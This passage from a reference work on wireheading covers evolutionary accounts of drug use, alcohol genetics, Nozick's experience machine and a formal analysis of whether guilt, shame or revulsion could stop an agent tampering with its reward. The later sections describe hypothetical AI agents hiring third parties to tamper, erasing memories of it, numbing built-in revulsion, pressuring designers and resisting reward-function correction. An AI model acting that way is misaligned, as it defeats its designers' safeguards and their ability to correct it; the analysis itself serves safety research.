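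The anthropologists Roger Sullivan and Edward Hagen have disputed this since 2002, when they argued in *Psychotropic substance-seeking* that people and drug-bearing plants evolved together over millions of years. In a later paper with Hammerstein, they describe a puzzle: people find nicotine, cocaine and morphine rewarding, even though these are nerve poisons that plants evolved to stop animals from eating them. In one experiment they cite, tobacco plants engineered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as ordinary ones.

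Their main evidence that the exposure is old is a family of liver enzymes called cytochrome P450, which break down foreign chemicals. Many of these enzymes evolved after plants and animals moved onto land about 400 million years ago. If human ancestors had stopped eating plant poisons, random mutations should gradually have ruined the genes, but in most people they still work. Another group sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people from several ethnic groups and compared mutations that alter the enzyme with mutations that don't. Without selection, the ratio of the two, adjusted for how many mutations of each kind are possible, would be about 1. It was 0.27 across all the genes and below 0.1 for several important ones, so selection has been removing mutations that alter the enzymes.

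Some genetic differences between populations may also reflect local plants. Unusually many people in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have extra working copies of the gene for CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like chemicals. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, which contains amphetamine-like compounds. This is suggestive, but Sullivan and colleagues admit that most such differences have no convincing explanation.

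They also doubt that pleasure explains most drug use. First-time smokers usually feel sick, which is the correct response to a poison. In an American survey from 2004, 34% of people had used tobacco in the past year, 11% cannabis, 2.4% cocaine and 0.2% heroin. The drugs that best fit the idea of an overwhelming false reward are among the least used. Law and price must account for part of this difference, though, and the number of people who use a drug is weak evidence of what it does to regular users.

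Hagen and Sullivan propose instead that people evolved to take small, regulated amounts of plant poisons because the poisons harm parasites more than they harm the person. Nicotine kills intestinal worms in livestock, and tobacco hornworms that eat nicotine gain some protection from parasitic wasps. In *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan predict from this that children should avoid drugs most strongly, and women of childbearing age somewhat more than men, because many plant poisons can damage a developing child. The rise in drug use during adolescence fits this prediction, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as parents keeping cigarettes away from their children.

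Better evidence comes from the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin. Roulette, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco use vs. helminths in Congo basin hunter-gatherers*, found that men with more of a nicotine by-product in their bodies had fewer worms. The theory predicts this, but a correlation can't show that people smoke because of worms. Hagen (2025), in *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating and the evolution of “recreational” drug use*, still presents the idea that drugs hijack the brain as the mainstream view and his own as a challenge to it.

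The enzyme evidence convincingly shows that human ancestors ate plant poisons, but it is much weaker evidence that selection changed how rewarding drugs are. Most plant poisons give no pleasure, and an animal needs to break them down whether it enjoys them or not. An efficient enzyme may even encourage use by making a poison easier to tolerate. *Sequence variants at CHRNB3–CHRNA6 and CYP2A6 affect smoking behavior* (Thorgeirsson, Gudbjartsson and colleagues, 2010) found that smokers whose main nicotine-clearing enzyme works slowly tend to smoke fewer cigarettes a day.

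The two accounts also conflict less than their proponents suggest. Ancestors who chewed leaves could have evolved to regulate their dose and still have had no defence against injected drugs. Sullivan and colleagues allow that heroin may be a mismatch. They also say that electrical stimulation of a rat's brain has no natural parallel in the rat's evolutionary history, and the same is true of people. Electrical stimulation involves no chemical for the liver to break down and no bitter taste to warn the user, so the defences Hagen and Sullivan describe would not protect anyone from it, even if they are entirely right about tobacco.

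### Alcohol as a test

Alcohol is a better test of whether selection can produce a defence against a particular substance, because geneticists know which genes change the body's response to it. The liver deals with alcohol in two steps:

alcohol → acetaldehyde → acetate

The body breaks alcohol down into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into acetate, which is fairly harmless. A variant of the gene ADH1B speeds up the first step. A variant of ALDH2 nearly stops the second, so acetaldehyde builds up and the drinker flushes, feels sick and has a racing heart. Both variants are common in East Asia and lower the risk of alcoholism.

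*The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations and expansion of rice domestication in history* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2010) estimates that the ADH1B variant arose between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, around the time people in the region began to grow rice, from which they could brew alcohol. The variant now makes up about 70% of copies of the gene in much of East Asia. To reach that share from a single copy in 10,000 years, in a population of 10,000, it would need an advantage of nearly 3% per copy. That is slightly more than the advantage in the second column of the table, where 1 person in 10 encounters the drug. The 3% figure is rough, because the population grew and the variant may have started from more than one copy.

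*Fast Principal-Component Analysis Reveals Convergent Evolution of ADH1B in Europe and East Asia* (Galinsky, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) found signs that selection favoured the same variant independently in Europe. This makes it less likely that the variant spread in East Asia by chance. It doesn't prove that protection from alcoholism was the reason, since faster processing of alcohol could have helped in some other way, perhaps against infection.

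Selection has not always worked against drinking either. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Carrigan, Uryasev and colleagues (2015) reconstructed ancient primate versions of an enzyme found in the digestive tract. A single mutation about 10 million years ago made the enzyme roughly 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. The ancestors of humans and African apes were probably starting to spend more time on the ground, where fallen fruit ferments, and the mutation would have helped them eat it safely.

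The variants that protect against alcoholism seem to work mostly by making alcohol less pleasant or speeding up its breakdown. They don't help anyone notice that its pleasure is false, and someone who flushes after a glass of beer has no special protection against cocaine. The protection can also weaken. Higuchi, Matsushita and colleagues (1994), in *Aldehyde dehydrogenase genotypes in Japanese alcoholics*, found that the share of Japanese alcoholics with one copy of the ALDH2 variant rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. The population's genes can't have changed much in 13 years, so the likely cause is that drinking became more common and more expected.

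People do differ genetically in their general susceptibility to addiction, which gave selection something to act on. *Multivariate genome-wide association meta-analysis of over 1 million subjects identifies loci underlying multiple substance use disorders* (Hatoum, Colbert and colleagues, 2023) found 19 gene variants linked to the risk of addiction in general and 47 linked to disorders involving specific substances. The general risk was most strongly linked to genes that regulate dopamine. A variant that weakened dopamine's response to every drug might also weaken its response to food and company, which may be why selection has not removed the general risk.

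### Safeguards that have other uses

Humans have no defence that evolved specifically against wireheading, but several traits that are useful for other reasons make it harder. Each has a gap that people can exploit with technology.

The most basic protection is that nobody can just decide to feel pleasure. In *Emotional Exploitation*, part of a draft of his book *The Emotion Machine*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes trying to work while falling asleep. He couldn't switch off the urge to sleep, but he found himself imagining that a rival was about to develop the same technique, and a flash of anger kept him awake. Minsky treats the mind as a collection of parts. In this case, the part he calls Work had no direct connection to Sleep and acted on it through Anger.

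An imaginary student asks Minsky why Work, one of the agents that make up the mind in his theory, can't control the others more directly. "Directness would be too dangerous," Minsky answers. If people could turn off hunger they might starve, and if they could turn off sleep they would wear themselves out. Few animals with such powers would have left descendants, so brains evolved to stop the mind from interfering with the systems that keep it alive. Elsewhere he applies the argument to pleasure. Anyone who could control it directly could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and "that would be the end of everything".

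The danger is real, but Minsky offers no evidence that animals with such control ever existed and died out. The connections may never have evolved, in which case selection had nothing to remove. The barrier is also incomplete. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, showed people a live reading of activity in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells. People learned to raise the activity by thinking motivating thoughts, and could still do so after the reading was gone. This is far from pressing a lever for pleasure, but it suggests that people lack such control partly because they lack information about their own brains, which a machine can supply.

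Minsky's own trick shows the other weakness, which is that a mind that can't reach a system directly will look for an indirect route. Caffeine, which he lists among the ordinary ways of staying awake, is one such route. Drugs and electrodes are others, since a person who can't will a dopamine cell to fire can take a pill. Deep brain implants cost $30,000 to $50,000 and require major surgery, according to Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, and he thinks this rules out recreational use for now. He expects that magnetic fields, infrared light or ultrasound may eventually reach the same regions through the skull. The cheapest existing method, which passes a weak current from a battery through electrodes on the scalp, doesn't cause euphoria.

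A second safeguard is that people can't choose their beliefs, and many rewards depend on beliefs, such as that a partner loves them or that their children are safe. In Tomasik's example, an animal running from a predator can't calm itself by deciding that it is relaxing on a beach. He suggests that the parts of the brain that control action have no connections for rewriting beliefs. Romance is therefore harder to fake than sweetness. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet even to someone who has read the label, but someone who pays for compliments usually knows that they are paid for.

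People can still arrange to be persuaded. Tomasik mentions someone who joins a cult expecting to come to believe its teachings, and someone who reads a friendly news source to dismiss a troubling fact. Games and social media exploit a different weakness by attaching rewards to real scores and counts of "likes". A player who knows the points are worthless can still enjoy winning them, so true beliefs don't protect against this.

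The third safeguard is satiation. Tomasik explains it by the falling value of each extra unit of a resource. A tenth apple adds less to an animal's chance of survival than the first, so it should also be less rewarding. Satiation depends on signals such as a full stomach, which an electrode can bypass. Olds's rats did slow down when their electrodes were in the forebrain, so Turchin's claim that electrical stimulation avoids the tolerance that weakens a drug is too general. People can also get round satiation without touching the brain. Someone too full for more meat may still want dessert, and a company that sells food or games can keep offering slightly different products.

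Several drives also compete for control of behaviour. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, argues that a person would soon die if any one part of the mind could take over all the rest, and that urgent needs such as hunger and pain can therefore interrupt other activities. Suppose an animal's hunger grows from 0 by 1 point an hour up to a maximum of 10, and the animal does whatever has the stronger pull. If the pull of a reward lever is always 6, the animal stops after six hours to eat. If it is always 12, hunger never outweighs it, and the animal starves. The pull of natural rewards in an ancestral environment would rarely have stayed above hunger's maximum for long, but a device can keep its pull above that level.

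Technology can also weaken the drives that would interrupt a rewarding activity. Cocaine suppresses appetite, for example, and painkillers remove pain. Minsky adds that pleasure itself tends to suppress competing goals, so the safeguard weakens as the reward gets stronger. Technology that meets a need in advance also removes an interruption, but it can make the habit less deadly. Someone who has food delivered has less reason to stop playing a game, but will not starve.

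The last of these safeguards is attachment to particular people and projects. Tomasik illustrates it with a person who values their own happiness at 1, that of two children and a brother at 0.5 each, a spouse's at 0.3 and a best friend's at 0.1. The weights on the other five people add up to 1.9. If a pleasure machine would raise this person's happiness by 5 but lower everyone else's by 3, using it changes the total by

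5 − (1.9 × 3) = −0.7,

so the person refuses. This is how a present-goal agent reasons.

But this protection is limited. If the machine raised the person's happiness by 10, the total would rise by 4.3 and they would accept. They would also accept the original machine if someone else looked after the family, so that each of the others lost only 1 point. A person with no close ties and no project they care about has nothing to weigh against the gain in happiness. Turchin worries that mass unemployment combined with a guaranteed income would leave many people in roughly this position, though he offers this as speculation.

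Attachment also protects better against one large decision than against many small ones. An evening with the machine might give the person 0.5 points and take 0.1 from each of the others, for a net gain of 0.31. The person could accept each evening for that gain and end up with a habit they would have refused as a whole, because losing a hundred evenings in a row can do a family much more than a hundred times the harm of losing one.

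### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to use it, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to have the experience of doing so.

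Nozick's experience machine supplies a whole false life rather than bare pleasure, so it resembles the delusion box more than an electrode. Tomasik attributes people's refusal to plug in to their attachments, because inside the machine they would no longer look after their children or friends, or produce real art or knowledge. Nozick tried to rule out concern for children and friends as a reason by allowing everyone else to plug in too. But respondents may not fully accept that condition, and a parent may care about being with their actual child even if the child is happy in a tank.

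In surveys, most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84% of respondents would not connect. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers for *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

Refusal could reflect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine by mistake, and that they could stay or return to reality. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire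 artists living in Monaco. In a further version, he said only that real life was nothing like the life they knew.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven varied the method instead of the starting point in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018). They offered some people the machine, others a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and others a pill that improved their general functioning while keeping them in touch with reality.

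| Survey | What respondents could choose | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Connect to Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Connect to a similar machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for better functioning | 89% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, real life very different | 59% |
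| De Brigard | Stay, really a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay, really a prisoner | 87% |

Hardly anyone would stay in De Brigard's machine if people cared only about reality, and nearly everyone would if they cared only about keeping what they had. As a rough model, some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay wherever they are. The 16% who connect in Weijers's survey would then be the people who always choose the machine, and the 54% who leave in De Brigard's survey when they know nothing about their real life would be the people who always choose reality. The remaining 30% stay put. Using the version in which real life is very different, 16% always choose the machine, 41% always choose reality and 43% stay put. These figures are only indicative, because the two surveys used different people and wording, but both motives matter in either version.

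Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine without knowing it. This kept respondents' own fears and familiar lives out of the question, and 55% thought that connecting would be best for the stranger. People may care less about reality than they first appear to, or they may be less strict about it on someone else's behalf. The pill results suggest that the equipment also influences answers, since a tank and electrodes put off many people who would accept pleasant experiences from a pill.

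The order of events matters for wireheading. Most people say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine, but when De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in one, about half said they would stay, even if they had a fortune in Monaco waiting outside. Attachment may also partly explain why they would stay. Students who imagine that their lives so far were simulated still remember a mother and friends from those lives, and leaving the machine would mean giving them up for strangers.

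## What an emotion must do to prevent wireheading

People often avoid an act because they expect to feel bad about it afterwards. Guilt, shame or boredom might protect an agent from wireheading in the same way. A simple test is to treat the emotion as a penalty for tampering and ask when that penalty is large enough to prevent it.

Economists have analysed ordinary wrongdoing like this. Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, consider a person who would get a benefit u from an act, feel guilt g for doing it, and feel virtue v for holding back. The person acts only if

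u > g + v.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that guilt takes effort to instil and has to be equally strong for every act in a class, since nobody can teach a different level of guilt for each possible lie. They also assume a limit on how much guilt a person can feel, because repetition tends to dull feelings.

The four conditions below and the calculations on the ten-step example are original to this reference. In that example, honest work earns 10 and tampering earns 80, after a two-step break-in. Let c be the total unpleasantness of an emotion attached to tampering, measured in the same units as reward. The emotion deters the agent if:

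1. tampering triggers it, even in a form the agent has never tried;
2. the agent foresees it before acting;
3. the cost the agent foresees is greater than the gain;
4. the emotion survives the tampering, or the agent feels enough of it beforehand.

### How large the cost has to be

Tampering gains the agent 80 − 10 = 70 over honest work. If the emotion's penalty c is 75, tampering is worth 5, less than the 10 from honest work, so the agent works honestly. If c is 30, tampering is still worth 50, so the agent tampers and feels bad about it. An emotion that is too weak can therefore be worse than none. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel, 2025) makes a similar point about the law. The prospect of guilt deters some people, but the guilt of those who break the law anyway only adds to the harm.

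The penalty c needed to deter tampering also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over T steps, honest work earns T and tampering earns 10(T − 2), so c has to exceed 9T − 20.

| Horizon T | Cost needed to deter tampering |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 7 |
| 10 | more than 70 |
| 11 | more than 79 |
| 100 | more than 880 |

Any fixed penalty fails to deter an agent that looks far enough ahead. For example, a penalty of 75 deters an agent that looks 10 steps ahead but not one that looks 11 steps ahead.

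A bad feeling that returned at every step would not have this weakness. If it took 9 points from each tampered step, tampering would earn T − 2, always less than T. But most feelings fade. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, notes that the intrusiveness of an emotion often has a half-life. If a bad feeling starts at 9 points and halves at each step, its total never reaches 18, however long the run lasts. Repeated offences may weaken the feeling further. In one version of their model, Kaplow and Shavell divide guilt by 1 + G, where G is the total guilt the person experiences. When G is 1, a guilt of 75 deters only as much as an undivided guilt of 37.5.

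### Tampering that does not trigger the emotion

If an emotion carries a penalty of c and the agent thinks tampering will trigger it with probability p, the expected penalty is p × c. When tampering gains the agent 70, a penalty of 75 deters it only if p is above 70/75, or about 0.93. At p = 0.9, the expected penalty is 67.5, so the agent tampers. A stronger emotion leaves more room for error, since a penalty of 140 would deter the agent at any p above 0.5.

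An agent with several ways to tamper can also look for one that doesn't trigger the emotion. Suppose it has ten, and each has an independent 95% chance of triggering it. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one does not.

Human emotions probably have many such gaps. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, argue that even a situation our ancestors often met could shape an emotion only if it had recognisable signs. Darkness and rustling leaves are signs of a predator, but a false reward may have no such sign, because it can feel just like a real success to the person receiving it.

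An emotion could cover more cases by responding to slight evidence, but it would also discourage harmless acts. The economists Loewenstein and O'Donoghue give the example of dieters, who find it very hard to feel guilty only about food they don't need and become anxious about eating in general. Similarly, a machine with a strong aversion to any change in its own code would resist repairs.

Poor foresight weakens deterrence in the same way as poor recognition. If the agent expects only 90% of the guilt it will feel, guilt of 75 again counts as only 67.5 in its decision. An agent that has never felt the emotion may not expect it at all. It could learn from its first offence in most cases, but wireheading may leave it with no wish to revisit the decision.

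### Tampering that removes the emotion

If a bad feeling is part of the reward signal, an agent that controls the signal can remove the feeling too. Only what it feels during the break-in then counts against tampering. Suppose the penalty of 75 consists of 15 during the break-in and 60 afterwards. If tampering removes the last 60, it is worth 80 − 15 = 65, and the agent goes ahead. To deter the agent through distress during the break-in alone, the emotion would have to subtract more than 35 in each of the break-in's two steps, when a step of honest work earns 1. The recurring feeling that deterred tampering at every horizon is especially vulnerable, because nearly all of it comes after the break-in.

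An agent can also remove the emotion before tampering with its reward. Ainslie's *Picoeconomics* (1992) describes someone who wants to stand up to a bully but always backs down from embarrassment, and who might get drunk beforehand to weaken the embarrassment and find the courage. To prevent tampering, an emotion would therefore also have to deter the agent from doing anything that weakens the emotion.

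### Revulsion and third parties

Tyler considers an agent built from the start to feel revulsion when it thinks about modifying its goal system. He rejects the idea because the revulsion would give the agent a motive to hire a third party to make the change.

Hiring someone else to tamper could even yield more reward than tampering in person. In the ten-step example, the agent could keep working during the two-step break-in and earn 2, then collect 80. If it felt no revulsion at this, hiring would beat honest work at any fee below 72.

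The objection assumes that the agent can arrange the change without triggering its revulsion. If the mere thought of the change is repellent, hiring someone to make it should be repellent too. But the agent might avoid the thought by asking a contractor to "improve its results" without specifying how.

People behave somewhat like this with machines. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people requested more cheating when they could train the machine on examples or set it a broad goal instead of telling it what to do. A press statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can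 increase dishonest behavior*, adds that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. These findings support Tyler's worry about third parties, but they don't show that guilt restrained the people who had to spell out their requests.

Yampolskiy compares revulsion to hiding the reward function from the agent, and expects both to have similar shortcomings. He expects a superintelligent system to get around such protection. He also warns that hiding the function might make the system less capable, and that the system might pressure its designers if it learned that they had limited its access on purpose. He does not explain how these problems would apply to revulsion, but an agent that cannot bear to examine its goals cannot find faults in them, and it might numb the revulsion or persuade its designers to remove it.

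But the comparison fails for some kinds of revulsion, because revulsion can change what the agent wants, whereas hiding the reward function only blocks the means and leaves the desire for reward intact. Whether the agent could get around its revulsion by using a third party depends on what repels it. The following classification is also this report's own, and assumes that the revulsion is strong enough to outweigh the gain from wireheading.

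| What repels the agent | Does it tamper in person? | Does it hire someone? | Does it let someone tamper unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the change itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causing the change by any means | No | No | Yes |
| Being in the changed state, whoever causes it | No | No | No |

Theories of guilt also differ on whether a person can be guilty for what others do. In the formal model of *Guilt in Games* (2007), a player cannot be guilty for other people's behaviour. But a person who hires a thief has also acted, so whether guilt applies depends on whether it attaches to the theft or to the hiring.

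Revulsion at the outcome avoids Tyler's objection and also gives the agent a reason to stop others from tampering with it. But the agent must be repelled by being a wirehead, whether or not it knows that it is one. Otherwise, it could arrange the change and then erase its memory of doing so. It must also judge the outcome before the change, by its present standards, since tampering could remove any revulsion it would feel later. Such an agent is much like a present-goal agent that counts wireheading as a bad result. The designer also has to define the bad result narrowly, as getting reward without doing the work, so that the agent could still accept a correction to its reward function. An agent repelled by any change to that function would resist the correction.

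### Emotions that do more than set a price

An emotion may do more than add a penalty to be weighed against other goals. Tooby and Cosmides describe emotions as programs that coordinate the rest of the mind, including attention, memory, goals and learning. Someone who senses a stalker in the dark stops feeling hungry and no longer thinks about how to charm a mate. Fear temporarily removes those goals from consideration rather than outweighing each one.

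An emotion could keep tampering out of consideration in the same way. An option the agent never considers can't be chosen, whether its reward is 80 or 8,000. In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie explains how this might work. When people consider an activity, they first recall a brief label for what they know about it. If the label marks it as a dangerous temptation, they may stop there, before they find out that it is available. But if they already think it is probably available, that belief may be enough to make them look further. Stopping early also leaves them ignorant, and an agent that can't think about tampering will be poor at noticing or preventing it.

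Emotions can also form habits. If an agent feels slight distress whenever it moves towards tampering, and turning back relieves the distress, turning back may become automatic. A habit takes no effort at the moment of temptation, but it protects less well if the agent stops to compare its plans.

The most durable effect would be on the agent's values. Suppose an agent values each unit of work at 1 and each point of reward at 0.2. Honest work produces 10 units of work and 10 points of reward, worth 12 in total, while tampering produces 80 points of reward and no work, worth 16, so the agent tampers. If earlier guilt has taught it to value a point of reward at only 0.1, honest work is worth 11 and tampering 8. The agent now refuses to tamper even if it feels no guilt at the time. It refuses even if tampering would remove its guilt, because it decides by the values it has beforehand. A guilt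 of 30, too weak a penalty to deter the ten-step agent, could still be strong enough to change an agent's values in this way. The agent would still tamper for a large enough reward, because it still places some value on reward.

Yampolskiy thinks people can have stronger protection than this. He calls someone with a goal they would not give up for anything "essentially wirehead proof" and gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. He adds that commitment varies in degree, and that people who have achieved or lost a great goal are more likely to turn to drugs. He offers these as observations about history, without data.

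Ainslie (2021) disputes that emotions stand outside the competition between rewards. He argues that the brain has to compare all competing options on a common scale, and that emotions are themselves partly motivated. When another driver cuts him off, he notices himself testing whether to get angry, based partly on how rewarding the anger seems likely to be. He and a colleague found in an experiment that training could reverse the rise in heart rate that a signal of an electric shock normally causes. He accepts that emotions are partly shielded from motives, since nobody can produce bursts of anger in a set rhythm, but actors learn to produce emotions almost at will.

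If Ainslie is right, an agent could learn, for a large enough reward, to stop looking away from tampering or to suppress its distress. This weakens the case for emotions that block attention much more than the case for emotions that teach values, because an agent that has come to care about the work itself has less reason to unlearn those values.

### Binding oneself in advance

People also protect themselves by acting before a temptation arrives. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes people who know that their preferences will change by the time they have to act, and who would choose differently if they could make the final decision earlier.

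Preferences can change in this way because a reward's value rises steeply as it gets close. Suppose a pigeon values an amount of food A, after a delay of D seconds, at A/(1 + D). It can have 2 units now or 4 units in 3 seconds. The smaller meal is worth 2 and the larger one 4/4 = 1, so it takes the smaller. Ten seconds earlier, the smaller meal was worth 2/11, or 0.18, and the larger 4/14, or 0.29. At the last moment, only a bad feeling that lowered the value of the smaller meal by more than 1 would prevent the wrong choice. Ten seconds earlier, the pigeon still prefers the larger meal, so it needs only a way to commit to that choice, not a bad feeling.

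In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie describes testing this with pigeons. They took the small immediate reward on nearly every trial. When he let them respond several seconds in advance to make the small reward unavailable, some birds regularly did so. They did not respond when doing so had no effect, or when they could do so only just before the choice. This kind of precommitment therefore does not require sophisticated reasoning.

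People can bind themselves with outside devices, such as leaving money with a friend who will give it away if they overeat. They can keep their attention off a temptation, or stop an emotion such as anger before it builds up. They can also summon a competing feeling. In studies of delayed reward, some children resisted marshmallows by imagining that the marshmallows were mouldy. Each method has a drawback. Ainslie warns that controlling attention can hide useful information, and that someone who suppresses sexual feelings early may lose the capacity to enjoy them. Contracts with fines helped smokers, but only while the contracts lasted.

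Precommitment works only for an agent that, at some earlier time, prefers not to tamper. The ten-step agent prefers 80 to 10 from the start, so it has no reason to bind itself. Guilt felt well before the temptation could give it a reason. Fairly weak guilt could be enough, because it would only have to outweigh the trouble of setting up a precommitment device. The device would then have to keep working after the guilt stopped restraining the agent. The woman with the thalamic electrode asked her family to limit her use of the stimulator, but that protected her only while they could refuse to give it back.

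## Guilt and shame

A parent who spends an evening with a pleasure machine and leaves a child without supper may feel guilty about the child. If the neighbours find out, the parent may also feel ashamed. Guilt and shame respond to different things, so they would deter different kinds of wireheading.

### Two accounts of the difference

Psychologists have mostly explained guilt and shame by how people judge their own failures. On this view, called the attributional account, guilt concerns an act and shame concerns the whole person. A student who wants good marks and fails an exam feels guilty if she blames something specific she could have controlled, such as not studying, and ashamed if she blames something lasting about herself, such as being unintelligent. Supporters of the account tend to regard shame as harmful because it often accompanies aggression and depression.

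The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019), defends an evolutionary account instead. Our ancestors relied on relatives and friends to survive, so they damaged their own prospects when they harmed someone whose welfare mattered to them. Guilt corrects this mistake by making a person give more weight to the other's welfare and try to repair the harm. Ancestors also lost help if others came to think less of them. Shame limits that loss by stopping people from doing what others would despise or by making them hide it.

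The difference between guilt and shame matters most when nobody is watching, because guilt reliably arises even if nobody else ever learns of the wrong. In Sznycer's example of infidelity, someone who would feel both emotions might stay faithful, whereas someone who would feel only shame might have the affair and conceal it.

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma support this view of shame. In this game, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. When experimenters made selfish players feel ashamed, those players cooperated more if they moved second, because anyone could see that cheating at that point was selfish. When both players moved at once, a player who cheated could claim to have feared being cheated, and shame did not make selfish players more cooperative.

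People can also feel shame when they know they did nothing wrong, if others think they broke a rule. Because shame depends so heavily on what others believe, it is a poor detector of wireheading.

### Whether shame tracks other people's opinions

Shame can deter a theft only if the would-be thief feels it before anyone else reacts. Sznycer and his colleagues therefore predicted that the shame people expect to feel would match how much less others would think of them. They wrote short scenarios about discreditable acts and traits, such as stinginess, bad table manners and unattractiveness. One group in each country imagined that each scenario was true of them and rated how ashamed they would feel. A separate group read about someone else in the same situation and rated how negatively they would view that person. The two groups did not communicate.

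| Country | Scenarios | Share of variation in shame matched by disapproval (r²) | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 48% | 0.69 |
| India | 29 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Israel | 24 | 44% | 0.66 |

Shame in each country also matched disapproval in the other two. In follow-up experiments, disapproval matched shame but not other unpleasant emotions. The team later found the same pattern in 15 traditional small-scale societies, which makes a shared modern culture a less likely explanation.

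Each point in these correlations is the average rating of one scenario. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the results don't show how accurately any one person forecasts disapproval. A simpler possible explanation for the correlations is that both groups know how bad an act is by local standards and base their ratings on that. Some researchers think that shame responds to broken social norms. Sznycer objects that "norm" is too vague to explain much, and that shame often leads people to lie and hide, which is a strange way to promote conformity. His objection doesn't rule out that the two groups drew on the same knowledge of what is acceptable.

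The ratings also measure only imagined shame, so they can't show how often shame stops people from acting. Sznycer notes that nobody has yet collected similar data on anticipated guilt.

### Wireheading that nobody sees or minds

Sznycer's theory also says that anticipated shame should depend on the chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost someone d points of standing and has probability q, the deterrent is

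q × d.

In the ten-step example, tampering gains the agent 70 points over honest work. If exposure would lose it 100 points, shame deters it only when the chance of exposure is above 70%. A person who uses a device alone at home, with a 5% chance of discovery, has an expected loss of only 5 points. If the neighbours use the device too, the penalty for exposure, d, falls to about zero, so shame doesn't deter even public use.

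Guilt doesn't need an audience, but on the evolutionary account it does need a victim. The two emotions therefore leave some kinds of wireheading uncovered:

| Use of a pleasure device | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| A parent secretly neglects a child to use it | Likely | Weak while the secret holds |
| Someone with no dependants uses it, and disapproving neighbours find out | Weak | Likely |
| Someone with no dependants uses it in secret | Weak | Weak |
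| Someone with no dependants uses it openly, as everyone else does | Weak | Weak |

Even neglecting a child may not produce much guilt. In research that Sznycer reviews, guilt follows accidental harm rather than deliberate harm. He explains that people feel guilt when they have treated someone as less important than that person is to them. If they don't value the person much, there is nothing to correct. A parent who has come to care more about the device than about the child might therefore feel little guilt, even though such a parent needs it most.

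The attributional account leaves more room for private guilt. A novelist who wastes an evening on the device has harmed nobody, but may feel guilty about not writing, just as the student feels guilty about not studying. This guilt requires an existing ideal that the device interferes with, so it would do little to protect someone who sees nothing wrong with an evening of pure pleasure.

People can also avoid guilt by not finding out what they have done. AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, a press release about a study in 20 countries, reports that people acted more generously when they understood the consequences and would have felt guilty about a selfish choice, but that they often chose not to look. Shame about what others might think had little effect. According to Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, the findings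 cast doubt on the common assumption that people do good mainly for their reputation. A delusion box would make deliberate ignorance very easy, because it could show the parent a child who had eaten supper.

### A game in which guilt has a cost

It is not obvious how guilt could spread if it is unpleasant and makes people give up gains. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) studies this by simulating a population of agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and tend to copy whoever scores well.

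In a simple version of their game, an agent that cooperates loses c points and gives its partner a larger benefit, b. Defecting itself changes neither agent's score, but an agent that feels guilty afterwards loses γ points. Each pair plays 10 rounds. The agents follow one of six strategies. Two involve no guilt and either always cooperate or always defect. The other four begin by defecting and can feel guilty about it. They differ in whether guilt makes them start cooperating and whether their guilt is social.

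An agent with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever it defects. An agent with social guilt feels guilty only if its partner does too, and keeping track of the partner's feelings reduces its payoff by an extra γₛ.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1, γ = 2 and γₛ = 0.1, and consider only guilty agents that switch to cooperation. Their totals over 10 rounds are as follows.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
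|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | Guiltless defector | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | Guiltless defector | −11 | 36 |
| Social guilt | Guiltless defector | −1 | 0 |
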